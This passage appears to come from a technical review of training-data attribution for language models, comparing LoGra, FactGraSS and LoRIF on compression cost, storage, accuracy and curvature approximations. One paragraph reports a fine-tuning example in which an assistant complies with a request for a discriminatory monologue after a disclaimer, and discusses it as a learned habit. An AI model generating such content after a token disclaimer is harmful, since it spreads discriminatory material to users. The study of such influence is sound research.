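Here x and δ belong to the training example, and x′ and δ′ belong to the query. Training the mask therefore never forms a gradient, and for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer it adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of one per weight. The formula is for a single token; for sequences, each score becomes the double sum over token pairs.

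The learned mask is trained on GradDot, which leaves out the curvature term. Influence scores give extra weight to directions with little curvature, where gradients tend to be small and barely affect a plain dot product. The mask may therefore drop positions that matter for influence scores. The results are mixed. On a music-generating transformer with 13.3 million weights, the learned mask raised LDS from 0.319 to 0.373 at k = 8,192 but lowered it from 0.277 to 0.266 at k = 2,048.

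### Counting the operations

In the 4,096-by-4,096 layer with k = 64 × 64 and k′ = 128, FactGraSS needs no arithmetic for masking and 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications per token to combine the masked vectors, about 32 times fewer than LoGra. SJLT then takes 16,384 additions per sequence, which is negligible for a sequence of several hundred tokens.

The saving shrinks as the masks widen. Let c = k′/√k be the factor by which a mask is wider than LoGra's projected side, and let p be the number of weights in the layer. One side of LoGra costs about √(pk) multiplications per token for a square layer, and FactGraSS costs k′² = c²k. FactGraSS needs fewer if c²k is at most √(pk), which means

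c ≤ (p/k)^(1/4).

For this layer the limit is 8 per side, or masks of 512 entries. Hu and colleagues define the factor for the whole layer, as k′²/k, so their limit is 8² = 64. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary because it counts only one of LoGra's two sides. With both counted, FactGraSS needs less computation than LoGra for masks of up to 726 entries. The per-side limit falls as k grows, and at k = 1,024 × 1,024 it is 2, which the usual masks would reach.

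Hu and colleagues state the complexity for a single pair of vectors x and δ. For a sequence of T tokens, step 3 takes T·k′² multiplications, because the masked gradient is a sum of T outer products. The comparison with LoGra still holds, since LoGra also projects every token. But the paper's claim that the computation per example is sub-linear in the number of weights does not hold for long sequences. With k′ = 128, a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes 16.8 million multiplications, as many as the layer has weights.

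### Results on GPT2-small

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-small on 4,656 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured LDS on 481 queries using 50 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, and timed the compression on an A40 GPU. Here k is the projected dimension per layer.

| Method | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
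| LoGra | 0.119 (20.5 s) | 0.182 (21.0 s) | 0.234 (22.2 s) |
| FactGraSS, random masks | 0.113 (6.6 s) | 0.178 (7.4 s) | 0.236 (6.3 s) |
| FactGraSS, learned masks | 0.110 (7.3 s) | 0.186 (8.6 s) | 0.238 (6.3 s) |
| SJLT on each side | 0.124 (132.5 s) | 0.190 (133.4 s) | 0.239 (136.5 s) |
| Random masks alone | 0.103 (5.5 s) | 0.148 (5.4 s) | 0.239 (5.6 s) |
| Learned masks alone | 0.100 (5.9 s) | 0.162 (6.0 s) | 0.227 (5.8 s) |

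FactGraSS closely matches LoGra's accuracy and compresses about three times faster. The accuracy gaps between the two methods are at most 0.009, and Hu and colleagues give no error bars. In a similar test on GPT2-small, Li and colleagues found that the choice of queries alone produced confidence intervals of about ±0.01. The lower noise that the variance calculation predicts for FactGraSS does not show up clearly in these scores. Hu and colleagues also tuned the damping separately for each method on a tenth of the queries, which is fair to both but may hide differences that a user with a fixed setting would see.

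The sparse transform matters most when k is small. At k = 1,024, random masks alone score almost a fifth lower than LoGra on LDS. FactGraSS closes nearly all of that gap and takes two seconds longer than the masks alone. At k = 4,096, random masks alone reach an LDS of 0.239, matching the best method in the table. At that size, the masks keep 64 of the 768 input activations in a typical GPT2-small layer, and select 4,096 of the 2.4 million weights in an MLP layer.

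The small training set may explain this near-tie. According to the theory of Hu, Hu and colleagues, projected scores become exact for the training gradients once k reaches the rank of the curvature matrix. Here the rank in each layer can't exceed 4,656, so k = 4,096 is close to it or above it, and the kind of projection should matter less. With millions of training sequences, the rank would be far above k. The masks in an 8-billion-weight model would also keep a much smaller share of the entries, 128 of 4,096 per side instead of 128 of 768. The GPT2-small scores are therefore weak evidence that masking alone is enough in a large model.

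The measured speed-up is smaller than the operation counts suggest. For GPT2-small, whose layers are smaller than the 4,096-by-4,096 example, the counts at k = 4,096 predict a gain of 6 to 15 times, depending on the layer, but the actual gain was 3.5 times. LoGra's matrices have four times as many rows at k = 4,096 as at k = 256, yet its time rose by only 8%, so multiplication can't take most of the time. Moving data more likely does, because a dense projection reads every entry of x and δ however few numbers it produces, while a mask reads only the entries it keeps. Even so, masks alone take more than five seconds, which leaves FactGraSS little room to be faster.

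### Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Hu and colleagues then ran both methods on the 8-billion-weight model, using one H200 GPU and batches of 7 sequences. The data was 1 billion tokens from OpenWebText, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Compression means computing projected gradients from the captured activations and output gradients. Caching means the whole logging stage, including the forward and backward passes and disk writes.

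| Tokens per second | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, LoGra | 27,292 | 27,255 | 26,863 |
| Compression, FactGraSS | 72,218 | 72,684 | 73,811 |
| Caching, LoGra | 7,307 | 7,478 | 7,367 |
| Caching, FactGraSS | 8,584 | 8,594 | 8,681 |

FactGraSS compresses gradients about 2.7 times faster than LoGra, but the whole caching stage is only about 17% faster because most of its time goes to other work. The speeds at k = 4,096 work out to about 136 microseconds per token for LoGra, of which compression takes 37. FactGraSS cuts those 37 microseconds to 14 and leaves the remaining 100 or so almost unchanged. Even if compression took no time, caching would be only about 38% faster than with LoGra.

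FactGraSS shortens caching for the billion tokens from about 38 hours to 32. This saving is useful, but a much shorter run would require faster forward and backward passes or less text. The two methods used similar amounts of memory, as expected, since LoGra's projection matrices are already small.

Hu and colleagues did not measure accuracy in this run. They show one hand-picked training passage that matches a query, which is a sanity check at best. The evidence that FactGraSS keeps LoGra's accuracy therefore comes from experiments on GPT2-small.

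### What stays the same on disk

FactGraSS stores k numbers per layer for each example, as many as LoGra, so it speeds up building the store but not querying it. Li and colleagues found LoRIF more accurate than FactGraSS at equal storage on GPT2-small. They also tried masking inside LoRIF to speed up its projection step.

Coarse rounding also badly distorts FactGraSS influence scores. Heo and colleagues stored the GPT-2 gradients of several methods with one sign bit per number and one shared scale per layer, then compared the influence scores with those from 16-bit storage at the same projected dimension. Their GraSS variant, which used random masks on each side, corresponds to FactGraSS. For this variant, the median correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.33 with 12 KB per example, 0.08 with 24 KB and −0.21 with 96 KB. Randomly initialized LoGra had correlations of 0.60, 0.45 and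 0.09, and LoRIF stayed at about 0.82.

One-bit storage works best when the numbers in a vector have similar sizes, because it replaces each size with the average. Masks pass the unevenness of individual activations into the stored vector. Each stored number mixes only about four entries, whereas LoGra's Gaussian matrices blend every entry. This probably explains part of the difference, but not why LoGra also degrades as the vectors get longer.

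## Can the projected gradients be stored as low-rank factors?

LoGra and FactGraSS both store k numbers per layer on disk for every training example. LoRIF stores far fewer for the same k. It projects each gradient as LoGra does, but stores only a rank-c approximation of the resulting k_out × k_in matrix, as two matrices with c columns each. In most of the published experiments, c is 1.

### From one matrix to two thin ones

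Any matrix is a sum of outer products of mutually perpendicular vectors, and its singular values are the sizes of those terms. The best rank-c copy keeps the c largest terms and drops the rest. For each layer and example, LoRIF finds them in four steps:

1. Project the input activations and output gradients and sum over the tokens, as in LoGra. Call the result M.
2. Start from a random matrix V with k_in rows and c columns.
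3. Compute U = MV, then replace V with MᵀU, rescale its columns (and make them perpendicular if c is above 1), and repeat.
4. After the last round, compute U = MV once more, write U and V to disk, and discard M.

The copy is UVᵀ. Each round of step 3, called a power iteration, multiplies every term in V by the square of its singular value, so the largest terms soon dominate. Li and colleagues use 8 rounds for c = 1 and 16 for larger c, and found that more rounds did not improve the scores. If the two largest terms are nearly equal, 8 rounds may not separate them, but then either is about as good as the other.

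The two-token sequence from the worked example has a gradient M with rows (5, 6) and (1, −2). Starting from V = (1, 1), the first round gives (54, 68), a ratio of 0.794. The second round brings the ratio to 0.782, and the exact value is 0.781. The finished rank-1 copy has rows (4.80, 6.15) and (−0.59, −0.76). The first row is close to the original, but the second has the wrong sign in one entry and less than half the true size in the other.

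Storing the factors takes c(k_in + k_out) numbers instead of the k_in·k_out needed for the whole matrix. This saves no space for a 2 × 2 matrix but saves a lot for larger ones.

| Projected matrix | Stored whole | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 512 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 65,536 |

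A 256 × 256 projected gradient stored as rank-1 factors takes 512 numbers. That is an eighth of what LoGra stores for its usual 64 × 64 projection, although the projected dimension is 16 times larger. Doubling both sides of the matrix quadruples the storage if the full matrix is kept, but only doubles it if the matrix is stored as factors of the same rank.

The dot product of two examples does not require rebuilding the matrices. With u_a and v_a as the columns of U and V, and primes for the other example,

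M · M′ ≈ Σ_a Σ_b (u_a · u′_b)(v_a · v′_b).

At c = 1 this is a single product of two short dot products, the same form as for a one-token gradient. It takes 513 multiplications for a 256 × 256 matrix instead of 65,536. The number of pairs grows as c², so the advantage shrinks at higher ranks. With f = 4, the projected gradient of a GPT2-small MLP layer is 192 × 768. At c = 32, the factored dot product of two such gradients takes about 984,000 multiplications, while comparing two rebuilt matrices entry by entry takes 147,456. Rebuilding a matrix takes another 4.7 million, but each training example's matrix is rebuilt only once per batch of queries, so rebuilding takes fewer multiplications overall for batches of six or more queries. The influence score also needs a curvature term, which LoRIF truncates to r directions so that it fits in memory.

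A projected gradient also has exact factors, which are the projected vectors of its tokens. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution library that can hold a gradient either as token vectors or as the summed matrix. For each layer and operation, the library estimates which form needs less arithmetic. Both forms are exact, so the choice doesn't affect the scores. Exact factors grow with the number of tokens, which makes them a poor fit for storing long sequences on disk. Rank-1 storage in effect replaces all the tokens of a sequence with one artificial token that mixes them, so its factors can't show which word caused a match, whereas *dattri-LLM* can score single tokens.

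### How much of the gradient survives

Li and colleagues measured how much the rank-c copy loses on 1,000 projected gradients from each of their three models. The table gives the share of a matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) that the copy keeps.

| Model | Attention, c = 1 | MLP, c = 1 | Attention, c = 4 | MLP, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 37.6% | 30.2% | 67.8% | 49.3% |
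| OLMo-3-7B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 74.3% | 55.0% | 93.8% | 77.1% |

On the two smaller models, a rank-1 approximation is very rough. If it keeps 30% of the energy, the error is 84% as large as the matrix in Frobenius norm. Keeping 30% is still well above chance, since the best rank-1 approximation of a 64 × 64 matrix of independent random numbers keeps only about 6%.

The reason is that the terms in the sum over tokens are correlated. The tokens only have to agree on one side. If every x_t in a sequence points in the same direction x, with x_t = a_t·x, then

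Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ = (Σ_t a_t δ_t) xᵀ,

which has rank one however much the output gradients differ. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the work that brought EK-FAC to large language models, suggest which parts of the gradient might behave this way. They expect directions that represent a text's overall topic to be correlated over long stretches, and directions that represent grammatical roles to be largely independent from token to token.

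Apertus-70B compresses much better than the other two. Li and colleagues don't attribute this to its size, because its architecture, training data and projected dimension also differ. The limit on sequence length doesn't explain the gap, since they cut sequences at 512 tokens for both Apertus and GPT2-small. In their measurements, rank-1 copies were no worse at 7 billion weights than at 124 million.

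### Why the ranking can survive a poor copy

A score is a dot product with the query's gradient, so an error in the low-rank copy changes the score only to the extent that it overlaps with that gradient. In the worked example, a query whose gradient equals the first token's should score 54 against the two-token sequence, and the rank-1 copy gives 53.4. A query whose gradient equals the second token's should score 12 but gets 8.4. The first token contributes most of the sequence's gradient, so the copy preserves its contribution more accurately than the second token's.

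Shrinking the scores doesn't harm a ranking if it affects all examples about equally. The ranking suffers when an example's connection to the query lies in a minor part of its gradient. For example, if a long article has one relevant sentence and the rest of the article dominates the gradient sum, rank-1 storage may drop that sentence's contribution altogether, and the article falls in the ranking. This is a systematic bias towards whatever dominates each example, unlike the noise of a random projection, which has no preferred direction.

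Rank-1 storage also reduces that projection noise, because the saved space allows a larger projection. For a one-token gradient, M already has rank one, so the rank-1 copy is exact. With 256 numbers per side, the factors take an eighth of the space that LoGra uses with 64 per side. For two examples that share an input but have unrelated output gradients, the error is 0.063, half of LoGra's 0.13. Real sequences lie somewhere between this one-token case and a gradient that rank 1 can't represent at all.

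In Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT2-small, rank-1 copies kept about a third of the energy and about 60 to 70% of the ranking quality, measured by LDS. With f = 4, the LDS was 0.353 for whole projected matrices and 0.207 for rank-1 copies, using the same truncated curvature term. With f = 16, it was 0.208 and 0.139.

### Low-rank query gradients

Earlier work than LoRIF also factored gradients for attribution, but applied this to the queries. Grosse and colleagues multiplied each query gradient by the curvature term and stored the result as rank-32 factors. This let them hold hundreds of query gradients in memory at once, so that many queries could share EK-FAC's pass over the training data.

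A query gradient's rank is at most the number of tokens in the query, which is small for a typical question and answer. Multiplying the gradient by the curvature term removes that limit. In a model with 52 billion weights, Grosse and colleagues found that scores from rank-32 factors still correlated highly with scores from full query gradients, and they call the error negligible.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested low-rank compression of query gradients on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Scores for 32 queries and 4,656 training documents, computed with and without compression, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.96. A faster approximate factorization gave the same average. The study then used the compression to score 100 queries against 5 million pretraining documents on models with 7 and 35 billion weights.

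These results are reassuring about low-rank structure in general, but they provide little evidence about LoRIF at c = 1. EK-FAC keeps its query factors in the full weight space and compares them with exact training gradients. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a rank-32 query gradient takes 262,144 numbers, 512 times as many as a 256 × 256 projected gradient at rank 1. This is practical for EK-FAC because it stores gradients for only a few hundred queries, while LoRIF has to store them for millions of training examples. LoRIF also reduces the query gradient to rank c, so both sides of its dot product are approximate.

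Grosse and colleagues ruled out saving training gradients to disk because reading them back at full size would be slower than recomputing them. Projection and factoring together make reading them faster. LoRIF's smallest store for OLMo-3-7B can be read and scored in 36 seconds, whereas computing its gradients took almost three days.

### Higher rank or larger dimension

A user with more disk space can raise c, lower f, or do both. Li and colleagues raised c with f fixed at 4 on GPT2-small:

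| Storage at f = 4 | Curvature directions r | LDS | Store | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| Rank 16 | 16,384 | 0.306 | 255.5 GiB | 165.9 s |
| Rank 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287.1 s |
| Whole matrices | 4,096 | 0.353 | 2,297.7 GiB | 931.6 s |
| Whole matrices | 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,297.7 GiB | 1,548.0 s |

The higher rank explains only part of the rise from 0.207 to 0.306, because the rank-16 run also kept four times as many curvature directions. With whole matrices, keeping the extra directions added 0.035 by itself. Between rank 16 and rank 32 only the rank changed, and the score rose by 0.037 while the storage doubled. At rank 32, the score is within about 12% of the best whole-matrix result and the store takes up less than a quarter of the space.

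Li and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of space, increasing the projected dimension k helps more than increasing the rank c. In their experiments, quadrupling k at c = 1 doubled the storage and raised LDS more than quadrupling c, which quadrupled the storage. A plausible reason is that raising c gives a more accurate copy of a matrix that has already lost information in the projection, while raising k reduces that loss and lets the curvature term cover more directions.

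The individual scores suggest that the advantage of lowering f over raising the rank shrinks as f falls. At rank 1, halving f from 16 to 8 doubles the store from 4.1 to 8.3 GiB and raises LDS by 0.048, from 0.139 to 0.187. Halving f again to 4 doubles the store to 16.6 GiB but raises LDS by only 0.020, to 0.207. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 at f = 4 adds 0.099 over four doublings, or about 0.025 each. These runs used different curvature settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but near f = 4, lowering f and raising the rank look like about equally good uses of extra space. Li and colleagues used rank 1 throughout for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, since f was still far from that point.

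Projection is still needed to keep the curvature term manageable. Without it, a rank-1 copy of the full gradient of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer would take only 8,192 numbers, but the curvature term would have to work in 16.8 million dimensions per layer, and each of its r directions would be a vector of that length. Factoring the projected gradients then makes the store small. Neither step is specific to LoGra, so a TrackStar index could use rank-c storage as well.

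### LoRIF against LoGra on GPT2-small

The comparison covers three sizes of store, and every LDS value has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.01.

| Method | f | c | LDS | Store | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 8 | whole | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211.1 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287.1 s |
| LoGra | 16 | whole | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56.3 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
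| LoGra | 32 | whole | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |

In the two smaller settings, LoRIF uses almost nine times less space for the same score within error, and it answers queries 2.2 and 5.6 times faster. In the largest setting, it has a real lead in LDS, but it saves only 11% of the space and takes a third longer, because applying a larger curvature term adds more time than LoRIF saves on reading. EK-FAC still has a higher LDS than any of these settings, at 0.394, but it spends 20 hours recomputing gradients.

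Rank-1 storage at LoGra's own setting of f = 8 cuts the store from 574.9 to 8.3 GiB, a factor of 69, but it also cuts LDS from 0.312 to 0.187. A compression ratio at a fixed dimension is therefore not very informative unless quality is preserved, and the useful figure for GPT2-small is the factor of nine.

### The large models, and where "20 times" comes from

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the larger models by tail-patch score, with 1,000 queries for each model.

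| Model and method | f | Tail-patch score | Store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 0.546% | 1,638.6 GiB | 782.1 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% | 80.9 GiB | 35.6 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% | 647.4 GiB | 469.7 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 0.177% | 1,815.1 GiB | 1,087.9 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% | 333.7 GiB | 222.5 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% | 1,334.7 GiB | 843.8 s |

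The headline 20-fold saving comes from the first two rows, where both methods use f = 128 on OLMo-3-7B. At that setting, the projected gradient of an MLP layer is an 86 × 32 matrix with 2,752 entries, while its rank-1 factors have 118, a 23-fold reduction. For an attention matrix, the count falls 16-fold, from 1,024 to 64. Over the whole model, the reduction is 20.3-fold. Query time falls 22-fold, because nearly all of LoGra's query time goes to reading from disk.

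LoRIF scores slightly lower in this comparison, 0.495 against 0.546, and the confidence intervals (±0.05 and ±0.04) overlap. This loss is much smaller than the 40% drop in LDS on GPT2-small when f stayed at 8. The different metrics may explain part of the difference between the two losses. The tail-patch score for OLMo depends only on the top 8 of 2.2 million examples, whereas LDS uses the scores of the whole training set. Rank-1 copies may identify the strongest matches well but misorder the many examples in the middle of the ranking.

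The other LoRIF rows use the saved space for a larger dimension. At f = 16, OLMo's tail-patch score is 1.8 times LoGra's in 40% of the space. A LoGra store at the same f would take about 100 TiB, so nobody has measured how much rank 1 loses there. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF improves on LoGra by 1.5 times with 5.4 times less storage, and by 2.2 times with 1.4 times less. LoGra is a weak baseline on this model because, at f = 512, it shrinks an activation vector of 8,192 numbers to 16, which makes two-sided projection very noisy. But a whole-matrix store can't do better in under two terabytes, which is a practical argument for LoRIF.

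### FactGraSS with the same disk space

Li and colleagues also ran FactGraSS on GPT2-small, with k small enough to match LoRIF's two smaller stores:

| Method | LDS at 16.6 GiB | LDS at 4.1 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| FactGraSS, random masks | 0.097 | 0.053 |
| FactGraSS, learned masks | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| LoRIF, c = 1 | 0.207 | 0.139 |

LoRIF scores more than twice as high in both cases. For an MLP layer at the larger size, FactGraSS stores 1,024 numbers from a projection with k = 1,024, while LoRIF stores 960 numbers that approximate a projection with k = 147,456. Most of the gap probably comes from this difference in k and little from the quality of the masks, since LoGra needs 35.9 GiB to reach the score of 0.137 that LoRIF reaches with 4.1 GiB.

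FactGraSS's output can't be factored in the same way, because the sparse transform scatters the entries of the masked gradient into a list with no rows or columns. Masking alone leaves a matrix, so Li and colleagues also used masks in LoRIF. They masked the activations and output gradients, formed the small gradient matrix and factored it without applying the sparse transform.

At f = 4 this made the projection and factoring 1.39 times faster. LDS stayed at 0.207 with learned masks and fell to 0.199 with random ones, a change within the error. At f = 16 they were 1.35 times faster, but LDS fell from 0.139 to 0.126 with random masks and to 0.114 with learned ones. The timings exclude the forward and backward passes, the disk writes and the fitting of the learned masks. At f = 4 the saving is 0.16 milliseconds per example, or about 37 seconds over the whole training set, which hardly seems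 worth a new source of error on a model of this size.

### Do the retrieved examples look better?

Li and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the highest-ranked training example from LoRIF and from LoGra for 1,000 queries on each large model. The judge received the query and the two examples, each cut to 2,000 characters, but not the influence scores. It rated relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

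| | OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | Apertus-70B, LoRIF | Apertus-70B, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| Completely irrelevant | 17.8% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Judged better than the other | 35.1% | 8.0% | 40.8% | 9.1% |

The two methods tied on the remaining queries, which were at least half of the total for each model. In about 30% of all cases, they had picked the same example. LoRIF ran at f = 16 on OLMo and f = 64 on Apertus, so these results apply to its larger stores, not to the one that is 20 times smaller.

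One published pair shows the kind of failure the judge penalized. For a question about a quotient of a matrix group, LoGra's top example was a refusal to look up Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password, while LoRIF's was a problem on similar matrices. LoRIF also makes odd choices. For a request to describe a riverside Japanese pub, its top example was a short poem about a lighthouse, and LoGra's was a puzzle about a 10 × 10 matrix.

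Relevance is a weak test of attribution because examples can resemble a query without much affecting the model's response to it. RepSim, which compares internal representations, got an average relevance of 2.83 on OLMo-3-7B, well above LoGra's, but its tail-patch score was only 0.144%, about a quarter of LoGra's. LoRIF did better on both measures, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

LoRIF and LoGra both ranked one fine-tuning example first for many different sensitive queries, including a legal case about negligence and a text on the effects of verbal abuse, but RepSim did not retrieve it. In that example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue set in a fictional future, and the assistant reasons about safety, adds a disclaimer and complies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a habit of complying after a disclaimer and reuses it elsewhere. The example could also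 rank first because its gradient is unusually large, as with the error messages and repeated words that Hu and colleagues had to remove by hand. Replacing the assistant's answer with a safer one, fine-tuning again and checking the same queries would help to tell the two explanations apart.

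## How is the curvature term computed for factored gradients?

Low-rank storage shrinks the gradients on disk but not the curvature term, which is a k × k matrix, where k is the projected dimension. When k is large, this matrix is the first thing to exceed the available memory.

### The Fisher matrix of projected gradients

Second derivatives of a large model are too expensive to compute, so attribution methods build the curvature matrix from per-example gradients. For a model trained to give its data high probability, a common stand-in for the Hessian is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average outer product of the training gradients:

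F = (1/n) · (g_1 g_1ᵀ + … + g_n g_nᵀ).

Li and colleagues use the same matrix without the factor 1/n and call it a Gauss-Newton approximation. If each gradient g is replaced by its projection Pg, the average of the outer products becomes PFPᵀ, so the stored vectors are enough to compute the projected matrix. In the worked example, the two projected gradients are 12 and 0, so PFPᵀ is (144 + 0)/2 = 72.

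LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF all compute one curvature matrix per layer and ignore interactions between layers. LoGra's 96 matrices for Llama3-8B take 67 MB each, or 6.4 GB in total, whereas a joint matrix for all layers would take 618 GB.

Even one layer's curvature matrix takes a lot of memory when k is large. With 256 numbers per side, k is 65,536, and the matrix has 4.3 billion entries, which take about 17 GB at 32 bits. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason not to use 256 numbers per side, though doing so would speed up their sparse transform. Li and colleagues put the practical limit on k at roughly 100,000 per layer. An MLP layer of GPT2-small at f = 4 has k = 147,456, so its matrix would take 87 GB even before inversion.

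The time needed to form and invert LoGra's matrices also grows as f decreases. In Li and colleagues' GPT2-small runs, it was 6 seconds at f = 32, 1 minute at f = 16 and 13 minutes at f = 8.

### K-FAC: two small matrices instead of one large one

The outer-product form offers a much cheaper approximation. For a single token, g = x ⊗ δ, and the outer product of g with itself splits into an input part and an output part:

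g gᵀ = (x xᵀ) ⊗ (δ δᵀ).

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training, averages the two parts separately. If A is the average of x xᵀ and B is the average of δ δᵀ, then

F ≈ A ⊗ B.

The factorization A ⊗ B is exact if the input activations and output gradients are statistically independent. Its inverse also factors, (A ⊗ B)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, and applying it to a gradient matrix G gives B⁻¹GA⁻¹. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, A and B take 67 MB each, while the full curvature matrix would take more than a petabyte.

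In the worked example, the projected inputs are 3 and 2 and the projected output gradients are 4 and 0. K-FAC computes A = (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 and B = (16 + 0)/2 = 8, so its estimate is 6.5 × 8 = 52 instead of 72. The estimate is too low because K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent, but here the example with the larger input also has the larger output gradient.

EK-FAC corrects part of this error. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ B are Kronecker products of an eigenvector of A and an eigenvector of B, and each eigenvalue is the product of the corresponding eigenvalues of A and B. EK-FAC keeps these eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average of the squared gradient component along that eigenvector. The worked example has only one direction, so the corrected value is exactly 72. In a real layer, the curvature along each eigenvector is right, but the eigenvectors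 still depend on the independence assumption. The correction requires one extra number per weight and a pass over the full gradients, which is EK-FAC's slow fitting stage. Hu and colleagues note that the correction improves accuracy but does not speed up the computation further.

### What happens when tokens share the weights

K-FAC was designed for layers that process one vector per example. In a transformer, the gradient is a sum over tokens, and its outer product with itself has a term for every pair of tokens s and t:

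g gᵀ = Σ_s Σ_t (x_s x_tᵀ) ⊗ (δ_s δ_tᵀ).

*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen et al., 2023) describes two ways to handle this sum. K-FAC-expand treats every token as a separate example and ignores all terms with s ≠ t. For a 512-token sequence, this keeps only 512 of the 262,144 terms. Earlier work on transformers, including the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues, used this version without discussing the choice.

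The dropped terms matter most when tokens resemble one another. If all T tokens contribute the same outer product, the full sum is T² times a single term, but K-FAC-expand gives only T times that term, so it underestimates the curvature in that direction by a factor of T. If the tokens are unrelated, the dropped terms tend to cancel and the estimate is much more accurate. Real sequences fall between these extremes, since a rank-1 approximation of a projected gradient usually keeps at least 30% of its energy.

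Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that K-FAC-expand is exact for networks made only of linear layers and trained with a squared-error loss that has a separate term for each token. The proof does not apply even to very simple transformers, because attention mixes information between tokens.

K-FAC-reduce, the alternative to K-FAC-expand, replaces the sum of outer products with a single outer product of the average input and the summed output gradient. For the two-token sequence in the worked example, this gives the rows (6, 4) and (0, 0), while the true rows are (5, 6) and (1, −2). It is exact for linear networks that average over positions before computing one loss, as some image classifiers do. Language models have one loss term per token, so it fits them less well in theory, although it took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand on a small GPT-2 implementation.

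The choice between K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce made little difference when Eschenhagen and colleagues used K-FAC to train a vision transformer. K-FAC-expand reached the target accuracy in 72% of the reference run's steps and K-FAC-reduce in 76%. But an optimizer can work well with a rough curvature estimate, so this is weak evidence about attribution. When they used the curvature to choose regularization strengths for an image classifier, K-FAC-expand gave a better test loss than K-FAC-reduce (0.42 against 0.70 when training without data augmentation). *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) considers both versions for attribution and notes that a model that shares weights across several dimensions can use a different version for each.

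EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction should reduce some of K-FAC's error in language models. The corrected eigenvalues are computed from the gradient of the whole sequence, so they include the cross-token terms.

### LoGra's curvature matrix

LoGra factors the projection into P_in ⊗ P_out but does not assume that the projected curvature matrix also factors. It sums over tokens, then computes PFPᵀ from the summed vectors, so the matrix includes cross-token terms and any correlation between activations and output gradients. Choe and colleagues credit part of LoGra's accuracy to this, although EK-FAC has a higher LDS on GPT2-small.

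Hu and colleagues point out that K-FAC can also be applied after projection. If each side is projected to 256 numbers, A and B together would take about half a megabyte instead of 17 GB. This would solve the memory problem but reintroduce the independence assumption.

A Kronecker-factored inverse would also suit low-rank storage. B⁻¹GA⁻¹ has the same rank as G, so a rank-1 gradient would stay rank 1 after multiplication by the curvature term. LoGra's inverse is not Kronecker-factored and generally turns a rank-1 matrix into a full-rank one.

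### The damping lemma

The lemma with which Choe and colleagues justify projection rests on damping, the multiple λ of the identity added before inversion. It describes each gradient by its components along the eigenvectors e_j of the curvature matrix, measured in units of √h_j, where h_j is the eigenvalue:

c_j = (e_j · g) / √h_j.

The average of (e_j · g)² over the training gradients is h_j, by the definition of the empirical Fisher matrix, so the average of c_j² is 1 in every direction. In these units the damped influence score becomes

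influence = Σ_j h_j/(h_j + λ) · c_te,j · c_tr,j.

Without damping, every factor h_j/(h_j + λ) is 1. Directions with tiny gradients then contribute as much to a typical score as directions with huge ones, because dividing by h_j cancels the size of the two components. With damping, a direction with h_j = 100λ keeps 99% of its contribution, one with h_j = λ keeps half, and one with h_j = λ/100 keeps 1%.

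The lemma assumes that the empirical Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian and that query gradients follow the same distribution as training gradients. Choe and colleagues justify the second assumption on the grounds that their queries are text sampled from the model. That assumption is less safe for unusual outputs, which are often the ones people want to trace. A query gradient can have a large component in a direction where training gradients are small, and damping then removes a large term from the score.

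### Principal components as projections

LoGra's principal-component option is meant to leave out the directions that damping nearly erases. The ideal P would have the top eigenvectors of F as its rows, but F is far too large to decompose. Choe and colleagues approximate them with K-FAC:

1. Run over the training data and collect A and B for each layer.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices.
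3. Use the top k_in eigenvectors of A as the rows of P_in and the top k_out eigenvectors of B as the rows of P_out.

This amounts to a principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations and output gradients without subtracting their means. It requires an extra pass over the data before logging the gradients.

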